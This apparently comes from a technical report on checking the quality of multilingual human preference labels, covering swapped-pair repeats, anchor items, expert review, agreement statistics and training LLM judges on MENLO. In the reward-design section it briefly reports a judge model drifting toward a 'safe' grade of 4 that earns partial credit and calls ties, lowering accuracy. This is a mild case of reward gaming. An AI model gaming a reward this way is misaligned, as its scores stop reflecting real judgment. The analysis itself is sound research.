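The easiest check is how long each item took. PARIKSHA's answers could be 300 words long, so reading a pair could take three minutes at 200 words a minute. Its annotators took about five minutes per item. Someone who finishes a long pair in 20 seconds can't have read it, but taking six minutes doesn't prove careful reading, because the annotator may have taken a break.

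The safest comparison is between annotators working in the same language. A minimum time based on English reading speed in characters per minute would be much too short for Chinese, where one character can be a whole word. Answers in HelpSteer3's multilingual part average 1,157 characters, compared with 1,734 in its general part, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to scripts such as Chinese and Korean.

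A team can also show people the same pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Watts and colleagues did this with 10% of PARIKSHA's pairs, about 1,970 repeats. On average, the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. Someone who always picks the first answer would change their verdict every time, and someone who tosses a coin would change it about half the time.

Watts and colleagues report these rates by language, not by annotator. If the verdict is the majority of three votes, one careless annotator can go unnoticed, because the majority stays the same as long as the two careful annotators' votes do. Finding the careless annotator requires calculating each annotator's rate.

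An annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either can still pass checks for consistency, speed and agreement. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't change their lengths, so this person would be 100% consistent and look better than careful annotators, who sometimes change their minds about close pairs. Waiting a few minutes before each click would satisfy a minimum time requirement. This person would also agree with the others fairly often, because PARIKSHA's annotators chose the longer answer roughly 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer.

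Consistency is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. In the same study, the AI judge, GPT-4, was also more than 90% consistent on swapped pairs, but it was worse than people at noticing grammatical mistakes in Indian languages. When human graders had found invented facts in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, far more often than people did.

When several people judge the same pairs, the team can calculate how often each person disagrees with the others. Someone who clicks at random will have a high rate, and someone who reads the scale backwards will have an even higher one. But the only person who notices a fault will also have a high rate. If two Czech annotators overlook the misused *designován* in the hotel pitch and a third marks the pitch down for it, the third will look unreliable.

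HelpSteer3's filter can discard correct labels because it keeps only the three that agree best. Wang and colleagues collect three to five labels per pair, and drop the pair if even the closest three differ by more than 2 points. Suppose the labels are 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, where positive numbers favour answer B. The filter keeps the first three, so B wins, and discards the labels from the two people who clearly preferred A. Those two may have been careless, or they may have seen an error that the others missed. When someone often disagrees with the other annotators, it is better to have a native speaker check their work than to delete it unread.

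### Items with a known answer

Teams can also mix in anchor items, which already have a label the team trusts, called a gold label. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used anchors in 14 languages while building a test of whether AI models can recognise inappropriate values in an answer, such as excuses for illegal acts or insulting stereotypes. Native speakers marked each answer as appropriate or inappropriate, and ten of every 50 items were anchors.

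The anchors came from answers that three AI models had all judged inappropriate, so nobody on the team had to read them. The researchers considered a language's annotations satisfactory if the native speakers also marked more than 95% of its anchors inappropriate. A language with all seven of the study's topics had 70 anchors, so an annotator could miss three and still pass.

The correct answer for every anchor is "inappropriate", so someone who marked all 50 items that way would score 100% on this check. All three models had called another ten of every 50 items appropriate, and including some of those as anchors would have caught such a person.

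Using AI models to choose the gold labels can also penalise annotators who honestly disagree. Chen and colleagues had Google's Gemini judge 500 answers while playing people from ten national backgrounds, and its French and Russian characters agreed on fewer than 70% of them. These judgments were simulated, not collected from French and Russian people, but real annotators may also differ from the models on values. The anchors were probably clearer than most items, since all three models had to agree on them. Still, selecting annotators by how well they agree with AI is risky when their labels are meant to correct AI judges.

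A team can make anchors for preference labels by damaging a good answer. It takes a Nepali answer that several people have graded highly and makes a worse copy, for example by cutting it off mid-sentence or pasting in an unrelated paragraph. Annotators then compare the copy with the original, which should win. Community Alignment uses similar attention tests, in which only one answer is relevant to the prompt.

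The damage has to make the answer worse, which can be hard to ensure. Cutting the last paragraph of a rambling answer may improve it, and reordering a list of tips may make no difference. The damaged copy should also be the longer one in about half the anchors. Otherwise, an annotator who always picks the longer answer will pass this check too.

Anchors of this kind test only whether annotators catch obvious errors. If someone who knows no Nepali can create a fault, someone who knows very little Nepali can probably spot it. Passing shows that annotators read the answers, but not that they can tell a polite sentence from a stiff one.

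Subtler anchors need a native speaker. In RM-Bench, a test for reward models that Wang and colleagues use, the rejected answers contain deliberate errors, sometimes of a single word, and people checked both versions. A language model can suggest such errors, but it is least reliable in the languages where the team most needs help. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) covers 30 languages with test data that GPT-4 helped to create. It leaves out others, including Amharic, Hausa and Tamil, because even the best models tried wrote them badly. Newer models may do better, but a native speaker still has to confirm that each inserted error is an error.

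### Native speakers who check native speakers

In MENLO, expert annotators in 43 languages gave gold labels to a subset of the pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues compared these with the vendor's labels and used quality reports on the vendor's work to follow up discrepancies. The team didn't need to read Nepali, for example, to see that two numerical labels differed, and they could ask the expert why. Experts and vendor annotators could also add unclear cases to a shared log or raise them in the weekly question sessions.

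An annotator's grades can differ from the expert's without changing which answer is preferred. If the expert grades two answers 4 and 3, a strict annotator who gives them 3 and 2 still prefers the first. An annotator who gives them 3 and 4 is also off by one point on each grade, but reverses the preference. A team training a reward model on preferences should therefore check how often annotators prefer the same answer as the expert, as well as how close their grades are.

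With only one expert, it is hard to tell whether the expert is right. Experts can have bad days, or favour the usage of their own city. The other annotators' labels give some indication. Suppose the expert picks the better answer 95% of the time, three annotators each do so 80% of the time, and all four make their mistakes independently. When all three annotators contradict the expert, there are two possibilities:

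expert right, all three wrong: 0.95 × 0.2³ = 0.0076

expert wrong, all three right: 0.05 × 0.8³ = 0.0256

When all three annotators contradict the expert, the expert is wrong about 77% of the time. When only two do, the expert is right about 83% of the time. A team could therefore let the expert overrule a two-to-one majority of annotators, but should get another opinion when all three disagree with the expert. The calculation fails if the annotators' mistakes are not independent, for example because the same training video taught all three a wrong rule.

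A second expert is a more direct solution. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, hired two for each of 13 language pairs, such as English to Zulu, to mark errors in machine translations and score each translation from 0 to 100. Candidates were bilingual native speakers and took a test of 22 items, two of them repeats. Without needing to know Zulu, the researchers could look for scores that contradicted the candidate's own marks, such as a score below 80 with no error marked, or a perfect score despite a marked error. They also wanted the scores for a repeated item to be less than 5 points apart. The two people chosen for each pair had to score within 20 points of each other on more than 80% of items and pass a manual review.

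After the test, the two evaluators in each pair scored the same 300 translations. Rank correlation is 1 when two people put the translations in the same order and near 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation between the evaluators' scores was 0.78 for Kikuyu, but 0.25 for Igbo and only 0.11 for Zulu, although the Igbo and Zulu evaluators had passed the same kind of test.

The 20-point rule may help to explain this, because Zulu translations generally got high scores. If two people score nearly everything between 81 and 100, their scores will nearly always be less than 20 points apart, even if they rank the translations in opposite orders. Ordering translations of similar quality is also hard, so the low correlation doesn't prove that either person was careless.

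Li and colleagues left Igbo and Zulu out of their test data. After filtering, they kept 1,501 of about 6,300 Igbo items and 1,905 of about 6,300 Zulu items for training. For every language, they also removed items where the translation scored very high but had very little overlap in spelling with a version professionals had written from scratch, or scored very low but had a lot of overlap. Software can run this check in any language, but the check may discard correct scores for good translations that use different words from the professional version.

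When two native speakers disagree, a third can decide. Chen and colleagues had two people label every item and sent any mismatch to a third native speaker. Each label included eight checks on the question and answer. If two people agreed 95% of the time on each check, and the checks were independent, about a third of the items would still need the third speaker. If the two labels could not be reconciled, the researchers replaced the item.

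This kind of adjudication works well for facts and grammar, where the third person can look something up, but on matters of taste the third person only adds another opinion. Replacing items that can't be reconciled also removes some of the questions speakers disagree on most, so a judge trained on the rest would learn less about where people differ. Keeping the original labels alongside the final decision avoids some of this loss.

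Chen and colleagues also had five AI models recheck the answers that people had marked appropriate. If at least four models disagreed with the label, the annotators looked at the item again. This can catch faults that people missed, but there was no similar check for answers that people had wrongly marked inappropriate. An unsure annotator may also defer to the models. In preference data, such a review would shift human labels towards the AI judges' existing judgments, even though native speakers are paid to label because those judgments may be wrong.

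### Reading the reasons

HelpSteer3's annotators had to explain every choice in 10 to 50 English words, so a reviewer can read their reasons without knowing any of the 13 languages. Each of the 8,063 multilingual comparisons has at least three labels, which means more than 24,000 reasons, or about 240,000 to 1.2 million words. One person reading 200 words a minute could read them all in 20 to 100 hours.

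A reviewer who can read the annotators' reasons but not the answers would notice if an annotator pasted the same sentence under every label, praised the answer they rejected, or misunderstood a rule. A reason such as "Response 2 sounds more natural" is harder to assess, because it could apply to any pair and the reviewer can't tell whether it is true. Asking annotators to quote the words they object to helps, because the reviewer can then ask another speaker about one phrase instead of two whole answers.

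The drawback is that every annotator has to be bilingual. The hallucination study needed bilingual annotators too, because its instructions and the Wikipedia articles used as evidence were in English. The researchers recruited through Prolific and took a long time to find people who could do the work well. They blame the task's difficulty, but requiring English must also have made the search harder.

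Annotators could instead write in their own language, and reviewers could read a machine translation. This works for comments about content, such as "the station is nowhere near the hotel", but less well for comments about grammar. A Czech annotator might complain that the hotel pitch has *vytvářejíc* where its masculine subject needs *vytvářeje*. Both forms mean "creating", so the reviewer might read that the pitch has "creating" where it needs "creating". Teams should therefore leave quoted words untranslated.

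Two precautions from another field would also help. In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) used machine translation to compare accounts of wars in 20 language editions of Wikipedia. They repeated the work with a second translation service and got comparable results. They also translated the English articles into Spanish and back, so that the English text would be affected by translation too. A team could take both precautions with annotators' comments before concluding that, say, its Korean annotators give vaguer reasons than its English ones.

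When annotators record their reasons aloud, as in PARIKSHA, a reviewer who knows no Odia can still notice that a recording is silent, that an annotator has reused a clip, or that the voice has changed since last week, which may mean that two people are sharing an account. To understand the reasons, the reviewer needs an Odia speaker or software that transcribes and translates the recording, but speech recognition usually works worst in languages with little recorded speech to train on.

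### Annotators who ask a chatbot

HelpSteer3 and Chen and colleagues both let annotators search the web but prohibited them from using language models. Without that rule, native speakers might submit a model's judgment instead of their own.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey about collecting data from people online, cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. The true share may be higher, since some people won't admit it. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so annotators have less writing to hand over to a chatbot. But if they must also explain their choice in English, they are answering an open-ended question, and those with weak English have an especially good reason to get help. A fluent English explanation is therefore weak evidence that a person made the choice.

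Annotators can use a chatbot for some tasks without spoiling the label. An annotator who makes a choice, writes the reason in Korean and has a chatbot translate it has still given a native speaker's preference, unlike one who pastes in both answers and asks which is better. A program could provide a tool for translating reasons and prohibit only asking a chatbot to choose. Banning all chatbot use is simpler to state, but it gives annotators who only want a translation an incentive to hide what they did.

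Software that looks for machine-written text won't help much here. It can't analyze a preference recorded as a click, and even when it correctly flags an annotator's written reason as machine-translated, that doesn't show whether the annotator or a chatbot chose the winner. The labels may be better evidence. A team can have several popular chatbots judge the same pairs and check whether one annotator agrees with one of the chatbots far more often than the other annotators do.

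The most useful pairs for detecting annotators who rely on chatbots are ones that chatbots tend to get wrong. In languages with little training text, GPT-4o often preferred text that had been machine-translated into another language and back over the human original. An annotator who makes the same mistakes as a particular chatbot on a few dozen such pairs may be using it. However, native speakers and chatbots will agree more often as chatbots improve, so the team will find fewer useful pairs and should never treat agreement with a chatbot as proof. A short video call in which the annotator explains two or three recent choices to the expert is a fairer way to check.

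### A plan for one language

Suppose a team that reads no Nepali wants labels for 600 Nepali pairs. It has hired three annotators, who will each judge every pair, and one expert. The work comes in six batches of 100 pairs, with some extra items in each batch:

| Items in each batch | Number | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs | 100 | All three annotators |
| Earlier pairs with the answers swapped | 10 | All three annotators |
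| Anchors | 5 | All three annotators |
| New pairs chosen at random for gold labels | 15 | The expert, before seeing the other labels |
| Disputed pairs | Up to 10 | The expert |

At five minutes per item, each annotator works for 57.5 hours, including 7.5 hours on repeats and anchors. The expert spends up to 12.5 hours on labels, plus some time preparing anchors. The team makes 15 of the 30 anchors by damaging good answers. The expert makes the other 15, each with one small fault, such as a wrong verb ending or a pronoun that is too familiar for the person addressed.

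The first review comes after two batches, when each annotator has judged 20 swapped pairs. The team expects the same choice on at least 15 of them. Someone who guesses between two answers has a 2% chance of reaching 15, and someone who is 90% consistent has a 1% chance of falling short. The team also checks times and anchors, and compares each annotator's choices with the expert's on the 30 gold pairs. Someone who guesses would match the expert on about 15 of these, and has about a 5% chance of matching on 20 or more.

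Annotators record a short reason in Nepali for every choice. If someone's results look poor, the expert listens to some of that person's recordings before the team decides what to do. The annotator who always picks the longer answer would probably pass the swapped pairs but fail about half the anchors, and would struggle to give sensible reasons.

The expert needs checking too. The team pays a second native speaker with no connection to the vendor to judge the first 30 gold pairs without seeing anyone else's labels. This takes two and a half hours. If the two often disagree, the team has to find out why before using the expert's labels to evaluate annotators. The second speaker also looks at any later pair on which all three annotators contradict the expert.

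An early review limits how much work the team has to redo. If the team drops an annotator after two batches, someone else has to judge those 200 pairs again, which takes about 17 hours. If it finds the problem only at the end, the replacement has to judge all 600, which takes 50 hours.

The expert can't settle every disagreement. If three annotators each pick the better answer 80% of the time, independently of one another, they will split two to one on about 48 of every 100 pairs. The expert should review the ten or so where annotators recorded a factual or grammatical error as their reason. The team can leave the other splits unresolved and store each person's label, because both answers may be good when careful Nepali speakers disagree.

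## Measuring agreement and comparing it across languages

An agreement score summarizes how often people who judge the same pairs agree. Papers report these scores as evidence that their labels are reliable, but using them to rank datasets or languages can mislead when the formulas or tasks differ. For example, Whitehouse and colleagues list MENLO's 0.84 beside PARIKSHA's 0.54 and conclude that MENLO reaches higher agreement. The two scores come from different formulas and different tasks, so the conclusion may be wrong.

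### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Two people who toss a coin between answers A and B still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two people would agree if each picked A at their usual rate, such as 60% of the time, but ignored the answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

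The correction gives strange results when nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose one annotator picks A on all 50 pairs and another picks A on 48. They agree on 96% of the pairs, but expected agreement is also 1.00 × 0.96 = 96%, so

kappa = (0.96 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96) = 0

A kappa of zero is a fair result if the first annotator clicked A without reading. But kappa is also zero if both annotators read carefully and A was better almost every time.

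Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, ran into this problem in Japanese. They built CALQUE, which tests whether language models favour sentence patterns borrowed from English. Native speakers compared a natural sentence with a literal copy of a foreign pattern. In French, for example, *Je joue du violoncelle* ("I play the cello") is natural and *Je joue le violoncelle* copies the English. For one Japanese set, the first annotator had kept only pairs in which the natural sentence was better, so kappa was 0 even though the second annotator agreed on 70% of a sample of 50 pairs. The two annotators agreed more often on whether the preference was strong, with 86% agreement on the same pairs and a kappa of 0.70.

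How a researcher codes the labels can also change kappa. In the invented 96% example, suppose A is always the natural sentence, and the software shows it on the left in half the pairs. If the researcher records "left" or "right" instead of "natural" or "copied", each annotator picks left about half the time. Expected agreement falls to 50%, and kappa rises to 0.92 for the same choices.

CALQUE's main sets give figures for seven languages, with 50 pairs in each:

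| Language | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| French | 98% | 0.93 |
| Swedish | 94% | 0.85 |
| Japanese | 86% | 0.61 |
| Portuguese | 86% | 0.45 |
| Chinese | 84% | 0.65 |
| English | 78% | 0.56 |
| German | 78% | 0.55 |

The Portuguese annotators agreed more often than the English ones but had a lower kappa. Their labels were more one-sided, so the agreement expected by chance was about 75%, compared with about 50% in English. Fifty pairs is also a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the Portuguese kappa is wide. By the usual approximation, it runs from about 0.07 to 0.83, which includes the kappas for English, German, Japanese and Chinese.

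### More annotators and near misses

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label, averaged over all items. Expected agreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset match. If annotators use A, B and "tie" equally often, that chance is one in three.

In PARIKSHA, Watts and colleagues found 70% agreement both when people compared two answers and when they graded one, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 for comparisons and 0.49 for grading. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 35% agreement in comparisons and 41% in grading. The rate is probably higher for grading because the grades were less evenly spread.

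Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch equally, so it is a poor fit for ratings on a scale. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues used quadratic weights, which square the gap between two labels. On a scale from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better), a mismatch between 1 and 2 counts as 1, and one between −3 and 3 counts as 36. A mismatch between −1 and 1 counts as 4, the same as one between 1 and 3, even though the first two labels favor different responses and the second two both favor B.

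Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. The researcher has to choose a distance function, which sets how much each kind of mismatch counts. One option counts any two different grades as a full disagreement, and another squares the difference between them. Two researchers who choose different functions can therefore calculate different alphas from the same grades.

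The choice of statistic can greatly change the measured agreement when annotators differ in how strongly they judge. Suppose two annotators always pick the same winner, A in half the pairs and B in the other half, but one always says "better" (2 points) and the other "slightly better" (1 point). Kappa computed only on the winner is 1. On the full scale, ordinary kappa is 0, because the two never give the same label, while quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.80.

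HelpSteer3's two vendors differed in a similar way, with Scale AI's annotators giving stronger judgements than Translated's. If a program hired annotators from both vendors for one language, its kappa could fall even if they all agreed on which answers were better.

### The published figures

| Labels | Statistic | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARIKSHA, all comparisons | Fleiss' kappa | 0.54 | Watts and colleagues |
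| PARIKSHA, comparisons on cultural prompts | Fleiss' kappa | 0.50 | Watts and colleagues |
| PARIKSHA, comparisons on health and finance prompts | Fleiss' kappa | 0.57 | Watts and colleagues |
| PARIKSHA, grades for single answers | Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | Watts and colleagues |
| MENLO, grades from 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.84 | Whitehouse and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | Quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa | 0.857 | Wang and colleagues |
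| HelpSteer3, general, science and code parts | Quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa | 0.894 to 0.897 | Wang and colleagues |
| IndoPref, relevance grades | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.965 | Wiyono and colleagues |
| IndoPref, fluency grades | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.862 | Wiyono and colleagues |

Even the descriptions of these numbers vary. Watts and colleagues call 0.54 moderate, but add in a footnote that anything above 0.45 generally counts as strong.

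IndoPref's figures measure agreement between two groups of annotators. If each group's grade is an average over several people, the groups will agree more than individuals do, because individual errors partly cancel out. With eight people in each group, an agreement of 0.50 between individuals would become about 0.89 between the group averages. The figures cover only the grades, but the preference pairs come from a separate choice of favourite, on which people may have agreed less.

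MENLO has figures for 45 of its 47 language varieties, each averaged over the four qualities that annotators graded:

| Average alpha | Language varieties |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | Gujarati, Swahili |
| 0.84 | Greek, Indonesian |
| 0.83 | Brazilian Portuguese, British English, Chinese (mainland), Hindi, Indian English, Korean, Malay, Polish, Slovak, Tagalog, Turkish, Vietnamese |
| 0.82 | Bengali, Dutch, European Portuguese, Hebrew, Hungarian, Japanese, Marathi, Mexican Spanish, Modern Standard Arabic, romanised Egyptian Arabic, romanised Hindi, romanised Urdu, Thai, Ukrainian, Urdu |
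| 0.81 | Australian English, Danish, French, Nepali, Persian, Romanian, Swedish |
| 0.80 | Bulgarian, Croatian, German, Italian |
| 0.79 | Czech, European Spanish, Russian |

The table shows no sign that people agree less in languages with less training text. Gujarati and Swahili have the highest agreement, and Russian has some of the lowest. But the differences between languages are small. Within Australian English, alpha ranges from 0.73 for fluency to 0.89 for tone, a larger difference than between any two languages in the table.

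The average over these 45 varieties is 0.82, and only four of them reach the headline figure of 0.84. Pooling the languages may explain the difference. If answers are generally worse in one language than in another, its annotators all give lower grades, and this counts as agreement in an alpha calculated over the combined data.

PARIKSHA reports kappas for each language only in a bar chart, though Watts and colleagues note that agreement on grading was similar in all ten languages. HelpSteer3 reports a single agreement figure, 0.857, for all 13 of its languages.

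### When answers differ more

Annotators agree more easily when some answers are excellent and others are terrible. All the chance-corrected measures depend on this spread in quality, which is unrelated to the annotators' skill.

In MENLO, grades for tone have the highest alpha of the four qualities (0.86), and grades for fluency have the lowest (0.82). But Whitehouse and colleagues also report that two annotators' grades were within one point of each other less often for tone (77%) than for fluency (82%). The tone grades were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.35 compared with 1.11 for fluency. Expected disagreement was therefore higher for tone, so the same gap between two annotators lowered alpha by less.

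The ranking of languages can also depend on which agreement measure is used. For localised tone, Hindi annotators were within one point of each other 92% of the time and Bengali annotators 84%, but alpha was slightly higher for Bengali (0.85) than for Hindi (0.83).

Spread probably also explains why HelpSteer3's multilingual part has a lower kappa than its general part. With quadratic weights, expected disagreement is roughly twice the variance of the labels. The combined labels have a standard deviation of 2.042 in the general part and 1.700 in the multilingual part, so expected disagreement is about 8.34 and 5.78. Working backwards from the kappas gives the average squared gap between two annotators:

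general part: (1 − 0.896) × 8.34 = 0.87

multilingual part: (1 − 0.857) × 5.78 = 0.83

This is approximate, because individual labels vary a little more than combined ones. But it suggests that the multilingual annotators' labels were as close to each other as the general annotators' labels were. The multilingual annotators' kappa is lower because their labels were nearer the middle of the scale.

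### Filtering before measuring

Wang and colleagues attribute HelpSteer3's high kappas partly to its filter, which keeps the three closest labels for each pair and drops the pair if even those are more than 2 points apart.

Suppose five people give the labels −2, −1, 1, 1 and 2. The filter keeps 1, 1 and 2, and the pair enters the dataset labeled "B slightly better". Before filtering, the two people chose the same winner in only four of the ten possible pairings. After filtering, all three remaining people agree on the winner, and the average squared gap between two labels falls from 5.4 to 0.67.

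The filter can make even random labels look reliable. Suppose three people ignore the answers and each picks one of the six steps at random. Of the 216 possible sets of three labels, 60 pass the filter. Within these sets, the average squared gap between two labels is 1.47, while two labels from different sets have an average squared gap of 8.6. Weighted kappa is therefore

1 − 1.47 / 8.6 = 0.83

which is close to the 0.857 of the multilingual part. HelpSteer3's annotators were clearly not guessing, since reward models trained on the data do well on benchmarks, but the kappa alone couldn't rule it out.

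The share of discarded pairs is more informative. If annotators guessed, 72% of pairs would be discarded with three labels per pair. None would be discarded with five, because at least three of the five labels must favour the same answer, and labels that favour the same answer are never more than 2 points apart.

Filtering may still be sensible for training, because it removes some careless labels. But agreement calculated afterwards covers only the labels that remain, so a program that filters its labels should also publish the agreement from before filtering.

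### How much 0.84 means in MENLO

Whitehouse and colleagues also calculated alpha between AI judges and the human labels. Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, scored 0.84 without training on the task, the same alpha as the human annotators had among themselves. But it matched the human grade only 43% of the time and the outcome (win, loss or tie) 57% of the time.

Worse judges also had fairly high alphas. When Qwen3-4B graded one answer at a time without the grading guide, it got the outcome right 34% of the time, about as often as random guessing among three outcomes would, but its alpha was 0.76. OpenAI's o3 had an alpha of 0.66 when grading single answers for local facts, even though it matched the human grade only 14% of the time, less often than picking one of the five grades at random would.

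These figures raise the question of how the researchers calculated alpha. They describe it as accounting for chance agreement and missing data, which is true of every version. For grades from 1 to 5, a common choice is the squared difference, but MENLO's other figures don't fit that version. Two annotators' grades were within one point of each other 80% of the time, so 20% of the gaps were at least 2 points and count as 4 or more when squared. Even if all the other grades matched exactly, the average squared gap would be at least 0.20 × 4 = 0.80. The grades have a standard deviation of 1.20, so expected disagreement is about 2 × 1.20² = 2.88, and alpha could be at most

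1 − 0.80 / 2.88 = 0.72

If half of the grades within one point of each other differed by exactly one, alpha would be about 0.58.

The published standard deviation may describe combined grades, which vary less than individual ones, but that difference is probably too small to raise alpha to 0.84. More likely, the researchers used a different distance function or left out some grades. For the AI judges, they may have pooled each judge's grades with those of several people, in which case agreement among the people would keep alpha high. MENLO's 0.84 therefore doesn't show that its annotators agreed more than PARIKSHA's did. Comparing the two would require applying the same formula to the individual labels from both.

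### What a low figure can mean

Low agreement in one language is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the annotators did poor work. Suppose a program finds a kappa of 0.60 in Hindi and 0.40 in Tamil. The gap has at least five possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

Repeated pairs help to identify careless annotators. In PARIKSHA, the majority verdict of three annotators stayed the same on more than 90% of repeated pairs, although two annotators agreed on only about 70% of comparisons. If all the disagreement came from independent slips in a choice between two answers, each annotator would be right about 82% of the time, and the majority verdict would stay the same on at most about 84% of repeated pairs. The higher observed rate suggests that some of the disagreement was stable rather than careless, although the calculation leaves out ties and assumes that the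 same people judged the repeats.

**Vague instructions** can make annotators disagree, and clearer ones should bring them closer together. After a pilot of MENLO's localised tone task in five languages, Whitehouse and colleagues revised the prompts and guidelines. The share of grades within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84% overall, and from 74% to 92% in both German and Hindi. In Italian it fell from 79% to 71%, so a revision that helps in most languages can still lower agreement in one. If two annotators usually pick the same winner but one always gives lower grades, the program should explain the scale again before replacing anyone.

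**Poor answers.** When both answers are gibberish, people have little basis for choosing between them. In Odia, for example, human graders gave four of PARIKSHA's 14 models zero out of 5 on every question. Six of the 91 possible pairings are between two of these models, and people may well have split on those. But another 40 pair one of the four with a model that scored above zero, which should often be an easy choice. Bad models can therefore lower agreement on some pairs and raise it on others. Calculating agreement separately for pairs with good answers can show how much bad models affect the overall figure.

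If Portuguese usage differs between São Paulo and Lisbon, annotators from the same city will agree with each other more than with annotators from the other city. A program can detect dialect differences like this only if it records where each annotator is from and includes several from each place. HelpSteer3 reports one combined agreement figure for Chinese, Korean and the other languages, so it's impossible to tell from that figure whether readers of Simplified and Traditional Chinese disagreed.

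Careful annotators from the same city may still disagree because their tastes differ, for example in what they want from a condolence message. PARIKSHA's lower agreement on cultural prompts (0.50, compared with 0.57 on the others) may partly reflect differences in taste, although some annotators may not have known the answers. Taste is the most likely cause if annotators understand the rules, make the same choices when asked again and give sensible reasons, but still disagree with each other.

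A program should try to reduce the first three causes. Dialect and taste are part of what native speakers know about their language, so pushing annotators to agree on them makes the labels less accurate.

### The majority's label or everyone's

Most programs combine several labels into one before training, often by majority vote, which removes some mistakes. If three annotators each pick the better answer 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A single label is also easy to use for training a reward model or scoring an AI judge.

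Combining annotators' labels into one hides how much they disagreed. In PARIKSHA, if one annotator chose A, another chose B and the third chose a tie, Watts and colleagues recorded a tie. The result looks the same as when all three thought the answers were equally good.

Combining labels also changes what a reward model learns. Suppose six of ten people prefer answer A. A reward model trained on all ten labels learns to give A a 60% chance of winning. If the developer trains only on the majority label, the model learns that A is near certain to win, because training keeps increasing the score difference until something else limits it.

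Majority voting disadvantages minorities most when their preferences are consistent. If 30% of speakers prefer a religious reply when a user shares news of a death, they may be outvoted on nearly every such prompt, and the policy model will learn to give only secular replies. Keeping every label preserves their preferences in the data. If the dataset also has a code for each annotator, a developer can see whether the same people chose the religious reply each time or everyone chose it occasionally.

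Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment to preserve differences in preference, so the dataset keeps every individual choice on the 2,582 prompts that have at least ten annotators. They argue that personalising a model or balancing the wishes of different groups requires data that shows how preferences differ. Whitehouse and colleagues combined MENLO's multiple grades for their experiments, but they suggest that future work could use the individual grades to study such differences.

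Three labels are too few to measure how divided speakers are. If speakers are split evenly, three annotators will be unanimous a quarter of the time. Even ten labels give only a rough estimate. If seven of ten annotators choose A, the share of all speakers who prefer A could plausibly be from 40% to 89%.

Collecting ten labels per prompt also leaves less money for additional prompts. Ten labels on each of 2,582 prompts make 25,820 choices, enough to cover about 8,600 prompts with three labels each. Community Alignment gets some of the benefits of both more labels per prompt and more prompts by using many annotators only on its shared prompts, which account for at least 11% of its comparisons.

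If a program publishes every label with a code for the annotator, developers can use the individual labels or calculate a majority from them. They can't recover the individual labels if it publishes only the majority. For a language with few speakers, the program should publish few personal details alongside the codes, since other speakers might recognise one of only three annotators by age and home town.

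## What native labels changed in trained judges

Annotators can agree on their labels even when the labels are of little use for training. A developer can test whether the labels are useful by training a judge on some of them and checking whether it then matches native speakers more often on the rest. Whitehouse and colleagues ran this test with MENLO. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 experiments and the multilingual judge mR3 offer further evidence, but in those cases it is harder to tell what the native speakers contributed.

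### Training on MENLO's grades

Whitehouse and colleagues set aside 1,766 of MENLO's 6,423 pairs for testing and report using 4,675 for training, including 232 for choosing the best version of each judge. The test and training pairs add up to 18 more than 6,423, so 4,675 is probably a misprint for 4,657. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama4-Scout, a much larger open model that normally answers straight away.

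The researchers tried two kinds of training. In supervised training, the judge learned to output the human grades directly, without an analysis. In reinforcement training, it wrote an analysis, graded both answers and received a reward:

R = g(A) + g(B) + p − penalties

- g is 1 if the judge's grade for that answer equals the human grade, 0.5 if it is one grade off, and 0 otherwise.
- p is 1 if the judge's grades imply the same outcome as the human grades (A wins, B wins or a tie), and 0 otherwise.
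- The penalties are 1 for a missing or invalid grade and 0.2 for a wrongly formatted verdict.

For the two Czech hotel pitches, which annotators graded 4 and 3, the judge would earn these rewards:

| Judge's grades | Points for grades | Points for outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 and 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Giving a judge credit for near misses can make it less accurate. When the researchers rewarded Qwen for exact grades and near misses but not for the outcome, the share of test pairs on which it got the outcome right fell from 57.1% to 51.5%. This is probably because 4 is a safe grade, earning at least half a point whenever the human grade is 3, 4 or 5, and a judge that gives both answers a 4 calls a tie. With the outcome bonus added, accuracy rose to 60.0%.

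The main results show how often each judge got the outcome right:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Supervised | 53.7% | 60.1% |
| Reinforcement | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 58.8% | 61.1% |

Supervised training on the same human grades made Qwen worse. Whitehouse and colleagues blame the missing analysis, since Qwen is built to reason before answering. After supervised training, models tended to copy the placeholder text from their instructions ("your analysis and reasoning here") instead of writing an analysis. A developer who tried only this method on Qwen might have wrongly concluded that the labels were bad.

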